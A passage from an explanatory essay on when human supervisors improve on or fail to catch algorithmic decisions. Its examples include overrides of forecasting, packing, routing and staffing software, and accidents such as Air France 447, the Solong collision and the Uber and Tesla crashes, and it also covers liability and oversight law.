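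Five shops in one chain are a small sample, and managers can behave similarly for worse reasons. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a talk about another field experiment, describes store managers who postponed orders the program recommended and rushed to place others it hadn't recommended, and raises the possibility that biases led them to do so. The records don't show whether a manager ordered early to plan the week's work or out of nervousness about running out, so only the results can distinguish the two.

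Researchers can test whether planners improve on a program's forecasts by comparing both with actual sales. For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which the researchers saw as a general bias towards optimism.

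Planners probably make a large change when they know something specific, for example that a big customer is about to close. They may make a small one just because the number looks a little low. If so, a company would lose little by ignoring small upward adjustments. It should be more careful about ignoring large downward ones, because the planner is likely to have a reason for them.

Forecasting studies can't show what an override does to profits, because a company normally sees the outcome of only one decision per product. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha solved this with a randomised trial, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020). An American car-parts retailer had a tool that flagged poorly selling products for removal from particular stores. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations. For each product, the retailer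 followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the buyers in the rest, then compared profits over 12 months.

Overall, the overrides reduced profits by 5.77%, but for products new to the market they raised profits by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The overall result was negative because most of the parts were established or in decline. The gain on new products held up clearly in all the researchers' checks, while the overall loss was only weakly significant in several of them.

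The likely explanation is that a new part has no sales history for the tool to use, but buyers can ask about it. Car dealers do warranty repairs with parts from the original manufacturers, so those manufacturers know early which parts are failing. Buyers told the researchers that they often swapped such information with suppliers. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, similarly reports that managers improved forecasts when data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but made them worse when they gave in to pressure from colleagues or had the wrong incentives.

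Planners are more likely to improve on the program's decisions when a product is new, because the program makes more mistakes and the planner has a better chance of recognising them. A company could use this to decide who reviews what, which would do more good than telling all planners to trust the software more or less.

### Packers who take a bigger box

Warehouse packers get their evidence from handling the items. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba departed from the packing program's instructions for 5.8% of packages, usually by taking a larger box.

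Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons packers deviate from the program's solution. In an information deviation, the packer has information the program lacks and finds a better solution. For instance, a soft item may need less space than its listed dimensions suggest. In a complexity deviation, the program's solution would work, but the packer can't or won't carry it out. For example, the program may calculate that nine oddly shaped items fit in a small box if placed at exact angles, but a packer with a queue of orders may try twice and then use a larger one.

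The researchers trained a model to predict which packages Alibaba's packers would put in a larger box than the program prescribed, and changed the program to prescribe the larger box from the start for some of them. They tested the change for two weeks in August and September 2018 on 782,360 packages and 757 workers, randomly assigning orders to the old program or the new one, according to Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022) in their summary of *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*.

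Among the packages the model had targeted, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The new program had stopped giving some of the instructions that packers used to ignore, so the drop in switching does not mean that they became more obedient. The shorter packing time is better evidence of a real gain. Across the whole warehouse, average packing time fell by less, because most packages were not targeted.

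WashU Olin's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) reports that the new program uses more cardboard, but that the reduction in delays is worth more than the extra material. In an invented example, a large box costs 1p more than a small one, and a packer who tries the small box and gives up wastes 4p of time before using the large one anyway, which adds 5p in total. If the chance of giving up is 10%, prescribing the small box adds an average of 0.5p, which is less than the extra 1p for the large box. If the chance is 30%, it adds 1.5p, so the large box is cheaper. The two break even at 20%.

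The calculation assumes that the packer's behaviour is fixed. That is sensible when the dispute is over a penny's worth of cardboard, but it would be a poor way to deal with a worker who regularly skipped the straps on a pallet.

### What delivery drivers know

Amazon has tried to learn from drivers who change its plans. In 2021 it held a public competition to predict the routes of experienced drivers, with scientific support from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Amazon (2021) told entrants that a route's quality doesn't depend only on its theoretical length, duration or cost, and that experienced drivers have tacit knowledge of the places they serve. According to an Amazon announcement, this includes which roads are hard to drive, when traffic is bad, where to park, and which stops go well together.

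*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 9,184 real routes from 2018 in Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. The data are split into two sets, and entrants used the larger one to train their models. In that set, the average route had 148 stops and took 8.1 hours, of which drivers spent 4.5 at the stops and 3.6 travelling between them.

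A program that minimises driving time therefore deals with less than half the working day. The winners of the top prize worked out the fastest possible order of stops for 1,107 routes that Amazon had rated as high quality. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2021) reports that the drivers' routes took 12.9% longer on average, or about 23 extra minutes of travel.

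The extra driving time comes to only nine or ten seconds a stop. A driver who used local knowledge to save more than that at each stop, by parking closer to the door or serving two buildings from one space, would finish sooner than a driver on the fastest route. The data don't show whether that happened, because nobody drove the computed routes.

Cook and colleagues also found that drivers usually finished one of Amazon's small delivery zones, which have about seven stops each, before starting the next. Forcing the computed routes to do the same made them only 3.5% longer, so this habit explains about a quarter of the drivers' extra travel time. The order of the zones had a larger effect on the competition's similarity score, where zero is a perfect match. Grouping stops by zone lowered the score from 0.070 to 0.049, and also copying the driver's order of zones lowered it to about 0.005.

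Some of this must come from Amazon rather than from driver expertise. The company drew the zones, and its drivers start from a computed route that they adjust as they go. Amazon did not release those computed routes, so nobody outside the company can tell which parts of a route the driver chose or whether the changes improved it.

Promised delivery times don't explain much either. The drivers missed 647 delivery windows on those 1,107 routes, only slightly fewer than the roughly 695 that the researchers' program missed when it ignored the windows.

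*An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) uses the same data to infer simple rules that would have produced the drivers' routes. These rules predict new routes better than a model that learns only the cost of travelling between pairs of stops. A planner can read such a rule and ask a driver whether it makes sense. But the predicted routes are not necessarily the best ones, because a model that copies drivers will also copy their bad habits.

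### Too little trust and too much

Buyers who reject a tool that would have made more money may be showing algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in 2015 for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat a human. Participants seemed to forgive a person's errors more easily than the algorithm's.

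In 2018 the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the limit was as small as two points on a scale of 100. Allowing small adjustments is therefore an easy way for a company to win acceptance. But a manager who may change an order by only 2% can't correct one that is off by 50%, so managers may feel they have more control than they do.

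Skitka's students showed the opposite problem, automation bias. The planner's table shows that one person can make both errors in a single shift. She spoiled 90 good orders by trusting the program too little and accepted 40 bad ones by trusting it too much. Telling her to trust it more would reduce the first number but raise the second, so she needs better information about which orders are wrong.

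Whether people in a particular job override the program too readily or approve whatever it proposes probably depends on how visible its errors are and how much effort it takes to follow it. A packer who sees at once that the items don't fit would have to struggle with a small box to follow the instruction, so he may override too readily. A planner may approve anything, because she can't see that a line on her screen is wrong and can follow it by doing nothing. The same warehouse could easily have both problems.

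People also care about what the algorithm is deciding. WashU Olin (2021) describes a 15-day experiment in 2019 in another Alibaba warehouse, where 50 workers collected products for orders. Some received their tasks from an algorithm and others from a person. Workers considered the algorithm's assignments fairer and completed them faster. They had no reason to suspect an algorithm of giving lighter jobs to friends. Alibaba's warehouse staff don't seem averse or devoted to algorithms in general.

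People who seem averse to an algorithm are sometimes following a different rule. *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (2025) describes two trials in which a program told bus drivers when to leave so that buses would stay evenly spaced. On route 81 of the Chicago Transit Authority (CTA), drivers followed the program's advice less often when it differed more from the timetable. CTA had told drivers that it would suspend its usual enforcement of punctuality during the trial, but some may have been reluctant to break a rule they had worked under for years. Some also felt that leaving late would cut into their break.

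In both trials, drivers were more senior on average on the trips where they ignored the advice. Experience may give drivers more confidence in their own way of dealing with delays. The researchers warn that junior drivers may have faced different conditions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seniority. It also does not show that the senior drivers were wrong to ignore the advice.

### Overrides that exist only on paper

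A company can let people override its software and still discourage them from doing it. A planner who spends 30 seconds on each of 1,000 orders needs a little over eight hours. If she changes 150 of them and her employer requires a written reason for each change, at three minutes per reason, she needs another seven and a half hours, so she has to make fewer changes or miss her quota.

A little of this pressure may be useful. If she made only the 30 changes she was surest of, and 25 of them were corrections, errors would fall from 100 to 80. This would fit the finding that small adjustments to forecasts often make them less accurate.

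Blame distorts her choices in a less helpful way. She is responsible for a wrong change, but she can blame the program for a wrong order she accepted. If she expects a wrong change to do her nine times as much harm as a wrong acceptance, she will protect herself by changing an order only when she is more than 90% sure it is wrong. She will therefore approve some orders that she thinks are probably wrong, and the company's records will show that she agreed with the program.

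Scores for keeping to the planned route can have the same effect on drivers. Under a hypothetical target of 95% of stops in the planned order, a driver with 148 stops could move seven of them, about the number in one of Amazon's zones. A single closed road could use up that allowance by mid-morning. If the route later requires her to carry parcels across a fast road, she would normally reverse the order of two streets to avoid it, but doing so would now make her miss the target.

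Such scores also make the data a company needs to improve its routes less useful. If drivers lose out by deviating, the recorded routes will mostly repeat the plan, and a program trained on them will learn little from the drivers. Asking drivers for their reasons doesn't entirely solve the problem, because they may not answer truthfully. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (2026) examines delivery drivers who enter false remarks in the company's system. A driver might, for example, falsely record that a customer was out. The paper finds that this also reduces productivity, because drivers put effort into hiding it. The researchers regard the practice as strategic and doubt that pay alone explains it.

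Workers can also meet a target without doing what it was meant to encourage. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026) describes how food delivery platforms measure couriers' work by estimated arrival times and completion targets, and how couriers use workarounds to keep their numbers up. The platforms don't show couriers what is happening across the system, so a courier may be unable to tell whether a strange instruction is a mistake or makes sense for someone else's order.

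Amazon has been testing software that moves warehouse staff between areas as the number of packages changes. In July 2026 Business Insider reported, from internal documents and messages, that managers were overriding the software, asking engineers to switch it off and using loopholes to add staff hours. They complained that it cut staff after a brief lull and took people away from urgent work. It also didn't account for which employees were good at which jobs, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (2026).

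Amazon's planners drew the opposite conclusion. One document included the line "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026). The documents projected savings of nearly seven million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon says the report's premise is wrong, that it is testing the tools at a small number of American sites, and that the quotations come from an early planning document. It told Business Insider that managers still make the final staffing decisions, according to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026).

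The managers have good reasons for some of their overrides, but they also have an interest in keeping spare staff in their own areas, whatever the rest of the building needs. According to an Amazon document quoted by IT之家, the company can't truly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. This is partly right, since a manager who keeps ten people in place prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened with eight. But if Amazon enforced every recommendation, it couldn't see what would have happened under the managers' choices.

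The car-parts retailer avoided both problems by randomly choosing where overrides took effect. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe two field experiments that the online fashion retailer Zalando has also used to measure how its managers' changes to algorithmic prices affect the business. Amazon could run similar experiments on staffing, at least where a bad recommendation would cause only a delay.

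### What cost and time leave out

Almost all of this evidence measures money, time or forecast accuracy. The supermarket study shows that managers evened out the work of moving goods, which might reduce back strains, but it didn't count injuries. The competition data include the size of every parcel and the time between stops, but don't record crashes or falls. Merchán and colleagues mention that experienced drivers consider safety, among other things, so a route may be longer because it is safer, and a comparison of travel times would count that as inefficiency.

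Overruling a route could also be less safe than following it, even though the drivers whom navigation devices led onto railway lines needed to overrule their instructions. A driver may save time by parking across a cycle lane or reversing out of a blind drive, and an experienced driver may be especially good at saving time this way.

Even a very large trial may be too small to show whether a new packing rule changes the rate of serious injury. If nobody had been seriously injured while packing Alibaba's 782,360 packages, that would rule out only injury rates above about one in 260,000 packages. A 4.5% change in packing time was easy to detect, but if a new rule had doubled the injury rate from one in a million packages to two in a million, the increase would almost certainly have gone unnoticed.

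Counting rare accidents can also change whether a reviewer appears to save money. Suppose the planner at the container terminal wrongly rejects 90 sound loading plans in a year, at a cost of £500 each in delays, or £45,000 in total. If he also prevents the collapse of one top-heavy stack, which would have cost £2 million, he saves enough to cover about 44 years of such mistakes. An analyst who looked at an ordinary year would see only the £45,000 and might reasonably recommend taking away his power to reject plans.

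## Who answers for the accident when a human was nominally in charge?

If the top-heavy stack collapses, investigators will find within minutes that the container-terminal planner approved it, but they may need months to find out who left the measured weights off his screen.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for events over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system's reputation.

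### How blame reaches the nearest operator

One of Elish's main examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, meaning they no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, and this crew had about four minutes to do so.

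The stall warning misled the pilots because it stopped at extreme angles, when the computer rejected its sensor readings as invalid. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to cause the stall. The two control sticks also moved independently, so neither pilot could feel the other pushing the opposite way.

French investigators described a combination of equipment, training and crew errors, but American news reports focused on the pilots. A CNN article did not mention until its second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem. The company had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft.

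Elish traces part of this imbalance to aviation rules. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and they have not changed as computers have taken over most of the flying. Regulators certify the autopilot by itself, and nobody certifies its handover to the pilot, where the accident began. The autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, the only fault anyone can record is the pilot's.

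She accepts that operators make real mistakes. The staff at Three Mile Island did shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But less than two weeks later, a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline, even though the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged equipment that set off the accident.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its screen indicated that it had not delivered the dose. Press reports blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the cause. She expects operators to be blamed more when an accident is reported immediately.

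Elish studied mainly American public perceptions, not legal liability. A few famous accidents can't show how often the wrong person gets the blame. Fairly calling someone a "moral crumple zone" also requires an independent estimate of how much control that person had. Without one, a commentator could apply the term to any operator, just as an investigator can attribute any missed hazard to complacency.

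### How oversight rules can excuse a bad system

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on algorithms that governments use, for example to assess defendants or allocate benefits. He concluded that, according to most research, people could not supervise the algorithms as the policies expected. He argues that the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable and shift responsibility from the officials who chose those systems to frontline staff.

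Many of the policies require "meaningful" oversight, but none of them defines it. They typically call for a supervisor who can override the system, understands it and doesn't rely on it too much. Green argues that people often override algorithms for the worse, that explanations can increase their trust in wrong answers, and that training does not eliminate automation bias.

An agency can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than its staff and then blame the staff for not catching the algorithm's mistakes. Green describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

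In the invented example of the intervention chain, the safety case assumed that a vehicle company's supervisors were far better than they actually were. A vehicle could easily meet a regulator's accident limit under that assumption and still exceed the limit several times over on the road.

Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, test whether people could supervise it, and get public approval before using it. The tests would involve members of the public first, then the staff who would do the job. If Arizona had applied a similar rule to self-driving tests, Uber would have had to show, before sending out cars with Volvo's emergency braking switched off, that a lone operator could still spot a pedestrian after many uneventful trips.

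Green's evidence comes mostly from courts and public agencies, and some of it applies poorly to logistics, where planners and buyers sometimes improve on the software. But his argument still works if supervisors are useful, as long as the company counts on them for more than they can do and nobody checks.

### When it is fair to blame the person

Some supervisors have plenty of control. A ship's officer is certified for the job, may have half an hour to avoid another ship, and can change course without asking permission. Sailors on deck rely on her to look ahead while they work. Only she can steer the ship at that moment, although the company can improve the bridge of its next one.

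If any equipment flaw were enough to excuse her, almost everyone would be excused, because investigators can find a flaw on almost any bridge. The company could blame the manufacturer, and the manufacturer could reply that its product met the standard.

Before a lapse of attention, people often make a choice that makes the lapse more likely or more dangerous. An officer can switch off an alarm or send the lookout away, and a driver can start a television programme. A common objection to punishing the lapse is that punishment can't prevent it, because nobody decides to stop noticing things. The threat of punishment can influence the earlier choices, so they are a better basis for blame than the missed hazard.

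The person still needs enough time to act, working controls that they can understand, and the authority to use them. The Air France pilots had time and authority, but their instruments gave confusing feedback. The terminal planner lacked the measured weights. The pilots and the planner could still deserve some blame for an earlier choice, such as ignoring training, but not the same blame as someone who had everything they needed and did not look.

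### The collision of the Solong

On the morning of 10 March 2025, the container ship Solong hit the Stena Immaculate, a tanker anchored off the Humber estuary in England with more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel on board. The Solong was travelling at about 16 knots. The collision tore open one of the tanker's cargo tanks and started a large fire. Mark Pernia, a 38-year-old able seaman at the bow of the Solong, was killed.

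The Solong's master, Vladimir Motin, had been alone on watch since seven o'clock. According to the MAIB, neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge, and visibility was patchy, reportedly between 0.25 and 2 nautical miles. The tanker had been on the Solong's radar for more than half an hour.

A jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter in February 2026. He argued that he had kept a proper lookout and then made a mistake with the steering. The Maritime Executive's *Captain of Solong Gets Six Years as Court Cites "Complacency and Arrogance"* (2026) reports that he said he now realised he had pressed the wrong button and left the autopilot on. The judge examined this account in detail in a separate ruling, *R v Vladimir Motin* (Baker, 2026).

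| Distance to the tanker | Time left | The master's account | The judge's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 nautical miles | 30 minutes | He identified the tanker as a collision risk | He probably never identified it |
| 3 miles | 12 minutes | He was watching it by eye and decided to wait | Careful watching would have shown that it was at anchor |
| 1 mile | About 4 minutes | He tried to switch to manual steering, but the ship did not respond | He would not have confused the two buttons |
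| Between 1 and 0.5 miles | 4 to 2 minutes | He saw a lit button with a sticker on it and thought it meant manual steering | He knew the stickers well and was lying |
| 0.5 miles | Just under 2 minutes | He thought he had lost the steering and continued at full speed | He would have ordered an emergency stop |

The stickers, which had replaced worn labels, marked the autopilot button with a robot's head and manual steering with a ship's wheel. Motin said he had mistaken the robot for a smiley face. Baker found that the ship's other master had explained the stickers to Motin in April 2024, and that Motin had since sailed with them for months without difficulty.

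Motin was describing mode confusion, which the crew of the Manawanui experienced when they thought their thrusters had failed. That accident makes the judge seem overconfident about the buttons, since trained people can misread even a simple autopilot control. Baker acknowledged that such errors happen and can be disorienting, but the experts at the trial were master mariners, not specialists in human behaviour.

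The rest of the story is much harder to believe. The Manawanui's officer reported the steering problem about a minute after it appeared and tried to stop the ship, whereas Motin sounded no alarm and did not slow down. He had told police that the Solong could make an emergency stop in 600 metres, so he still had room to stop at half a nautical mile (926 metres). He did nothing for a minute after the collision except pull back the throttle when he heard the engine overloading. He also said nothing to his crew about losing the steering, even after they had abandoned ship.

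Baker concluded that Motin had probably kept no proper lookout for about 47 minutes and had seen the tanker only at the moment of impact, or too close to it to make any difference. Motin's own account would have made him more culpable, because it would mean he knew a tanker was ahead and kept going at full speed without warning anyone. Baker therefore sentenced Motin on the more probable and less serious version, describing it as "a gross failure to identify the collision risk".

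Baker sentenced Motin to six years. The guideline range for this level of culpability is three to seven years, and Baker started at seven before reducing the sentence for Motin's previous good record and other mitigation. He gave the record less weight because Motin had routinely sailed without a BNWAS, the alarm that checks on the officer on watch. This broke SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea.

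The judge did not find that the alarm would have prevented the collision and said it would be speculative to suggest so. The evidence supports that caution, because Motin denied having fallen asleep, and the chief engineer and the cook had spent 20 to 30 minutes with him on the bridge that morning. An officer who is awake but not looking ahead can keep resetting a bridge watch alarm (BNWAS) until the ship hits something. Leaving the alarm off shows how Motin approached the job, but it may not have caused Pernia's death.

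Motin was therefore not a moral crumple zone for the failure to keep a lookout. He was in command, he had half an hour, and nobody at the trial claimed a mechanical failure. He could probably also have found a lookout, because the ship had 14 people on board, five more than its required minimum. The Kairit, by contrast, had only two watchkeepers and no spare cabin.

His conviction doesn't settle what the company should have done. If he routinely sailed without the BNWAS, managers ashore had many chances to find out. In a short statement after the verdict, the shipping company Ernst Russ (2026) acknowledged the master's guilt and noted that neither side had alleged a mechanical failure, but it did not mention the BNWAS. Elish's argument fits best here, because convicting the master can make it seem unnecessary to ask how the company supervised him.

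MAIB may answer that question, but so far it has published only an interim report, announced in *Solong and Stena Immaculate interim report published* (2025). Its investigation covers watchkeeping on both ships, crew numbers, fatigue and the use of the area as an anchorage. MAIB investigates to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. According to its report on the uncrewed vessel X18, the current rules prevent anyone from using MAIB reports in court to establish liability unless the chief inspector or a court allows it. This encourages witnesses to talk about bad habits they would hide from a prosecutor.

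Before the trial, according to Out-Law News, MAIB had reviewed accidents in 2024, found no sign of a fall in merchant-ship collisions and groundings, and asked whether newer technology could do parts of the watchkeeper's job better. If many officers fail at a lone watch, imprisoning one won't make the job easier for the next, though it might persuade some masters to leave the BNWAS on.

### The Tempe operator and the Tesla driver

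After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe while its operator was streaming a television programme, Arizona prosecutors charged only the operator. Elish recounts that within days of the crash, the city's police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault. In 2019, a prosecutor from a neighbouring county, who took the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

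She deserved some of the blame, since watching the road was her job and paying attention would probably have made a difference. She also chose to start the programme, which is easier to condemn than a moment of inattention.

But Uber had removed the second operator, delayed the software's emergency braking and rarely reviewed the camera footage that would have revealed the driver's habits. She could not undo these decisions from her seat, and the criminal case assigned no responsibility for them. Uber settled privately with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash, so no civil jury decided how much of the fault was the company's.

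A jury in Miami did divide the fault in another case. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

Tesla argued that McGee was solely responsible, because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to him and 33% to Tesla.

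| Case | Consequence for the person | Consequence for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Solong | Six years in prison | None in the master's trial |
| Tempe | Three years' probation | No criminal charge; private settlement |
| Benavides | 67% of the fault | 33% of the fault; $243 million in damages, under appeal |

The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla appealed. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages (快科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026, relaying a report by the electric-vehicle site Electrek). They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied Florida's limit of three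 times the compensation.

The limit's effect on the $200 million in punitive damages depends on which compensation figure the court triples. Tripling Tesla's share gives a limit of about $129 million, which would cut the punitive damages by roughly a third. Tripling the victims' total losses gives a limit of $387 million, which would not reduce them.

How courts divide the cost of crashes affects what manufacturers build. Suppose a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road costs $40 a car and prevents one fatal crash for every 200,000 cars. If each crash causes $12 million of harm, the camera prevents $60 of harm per car, more than it costs. A manufacturer that pays nothing for crashes has no financial reason to fit it. One that pays a third of the harm saves $20 a car and so loses $20 by fitting the camera. A manufacturer recovers the cost only if it pays for at least two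 thirds of the harm.

Punitive damages can make up the difference but may also go too far. The $243 million verdict against Tesla is almost 1.9 times the losses the jury found. If every similar crash led to such an award, manufacturers might withdraw features that prevent more crashes than they cause. That part of the attorneys general's argument is reasonable. If only half of those crashes did, manufacturers would on average pay slightly less than the total harm. Many victims settle or never sue, so the size of one award is a poor guide to whether manufacturers pay too much overall.

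The Benavides verdict is a more useful way of dividing responsibility than the Tempe prosecution, because the jurors could blame the driver for most of the accident without clearing the company. But their percentages were a judgement, and another jury could have chosen different ones. 快科技 reports that a Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for driver-assistance systems stalled in committee in March 2026.

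### Does the law require a person to be present or effective?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, one of the best-known legal requirements for human oversight, says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

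On paper, this requires effectiveness and puts the duties on organisations, which should make it harder to blame everything on the supervisor. Article 14 mentions automation bias, but it requires only that providers enable supervisors to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness is a weak remedy, since training that explained such errors only partly helped Skitka's students. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch.

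Green objected that neither the 2021 draft of the Act nor any other policy he had found required testing people and algorithms together before use. The final Act requires providers to test their systems and manage the risks. A diligent provider would include the human supervisor in those tests, but another could meet the wording of Article 14 with a clear display, a manual and a stop button, without finding out how often supervisors pressed the button in time.

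Article 14 also does not apply directly to cars, aircraft or marine equipment, which the EU regulates under separate safety laws. The Commission must, however, take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The article covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including safety components used to manage road traffic and software that assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour. A program that only plans where containers go on a ship would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

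An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as managing workers, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it so that they can intervene immediately. Some of these vehicles will still need a "user-in-charge", someone in the vehicle who is in a position to take control. This person must be fit to drive but doesn't have to watch the road, and generally can't be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives itself. The company behind the system answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives.

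The immunity can end after a "transition demand", in which the vehicle tells the user to take over within a set period. Until that demand, the Act requires the user only to be present and fit to drive. The vehicle must give the demand in a way the user is likely to notice, allow enough time to take control, and keep driving safely in the meantime. It must also deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

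This fits the evidence on attention far better than telling someone to watch a machine that almost never fails. The Tempe operator and drivers using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) would not get the immunity, because their cars depend on constant monitoring. The law would at least make clear that they were still drivers.

A lot will depend on the length of the transition period, which the Act doesn't specify. Drivers in the simulator studies were slow to regain steady control, so a user given ten seconds could lose her immunity while still working out what the other cars were doing. Mode confusion would also become a legal risk, because someone who wrongly believed the car was driving itself would have no immunity. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

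Under the IMO's voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships, supervision should be effective and include "ample time" to override the system, but the master remains responsible even when ashore. The IMO plans to replace it with a mandatory code in the 2030s.

A master ashore could become a moral crumple zone much more easily than Motin. She might be responsible for a ship even though other people had chosen its data link, its alarms and the number of remote operators. If the ship hit a tanker after its system had sent her a request for help, the promise of ample time would protect her only if the records showed when the request reached her screen and what she could see there.

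## Which measures make human supervision more effective?

Verdicts and liability rules take effect after an accident. To prevent one, a company can either ask less of its supervisors or help them do more. Asking less is usually safer, because a lorry whose route avoids a low bridge won't hit that bridge even when its driver is tired.

### Removing the hazard or limiting the machine

Maps that account for the vehicle would address the largest group of "death by GPS" incidents, those caused by missing or wrong road details. A lorry's navigation program could treat an unrecorded bridge height as unknown instead of unlimited. But suppose a region has 1,000 bridges with no recorded height, and 30 of them are too low for the lorry. A program that avoids all 1,000 also sends the driver around the 970 safe ones, and he may tire of the detours and switch to a car app. Measuring the bridges on the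 busiest lorry routes would help more. Even with a perfect map, the program will plan routes for the wrong vehicle height if the driver forgets to update it after changing trailers.

A geofence is a software boundary that a machine may not cross, or outside which it will not switch on. Tesla could have used one to keep Autopilot off roads it wasn't designed for, which might have prevented the crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon. However, a geofence works only if the machine's position data is accurate. The Royal Majesty's autopilot had the ship's position wrong by 17 miles, so a geofence around the Nantucket shoals would not have triggered when the ship crossed it. A depth sounder can enforce a similar limit without satellite positioning. A ship's officer also needs a way to override the geofence, because she may have to enter forbidden water to avoid a ferry.

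Lower speed limits give the supervisor more time to react. Suppose a person steps out 30 metres ahead of an automated van that can brake at six metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, the supervisor has one second before she must brake to avoid hitting the person. At 30 km/h, she has 2.9 seconds. But faster traffic may run into a slow van from behind, and a ship that slows too much steers poorly and may drift in the wind.

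Automatic emergency braking has much more crash evidence behind it. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses US insurance claims, studied Mazdas that use a radar or laser sensor to monitor the distance to the vehicle ahead. The system warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes by itself if one is imminent. Cars with this feature alone had 13% fewer property damage claims, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* reports that front crash prevention cut front-to-rear collisions by 50%.

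Both figures can be right, because claims also cover parking scrapes and other damage that forward braking can't prevent. If front-to-rear collisions caused a quarter of all claims, halving them would reduce claims by 12.5%. The benefits also add up as carmakers combine features such as braking and lane departure prevention, according to *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), HLDI's sister organisation.

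The main new danger is unnecessary braking, which can cause a rear-end collision. Uber added its one-second delay before braking because it was worried about this.

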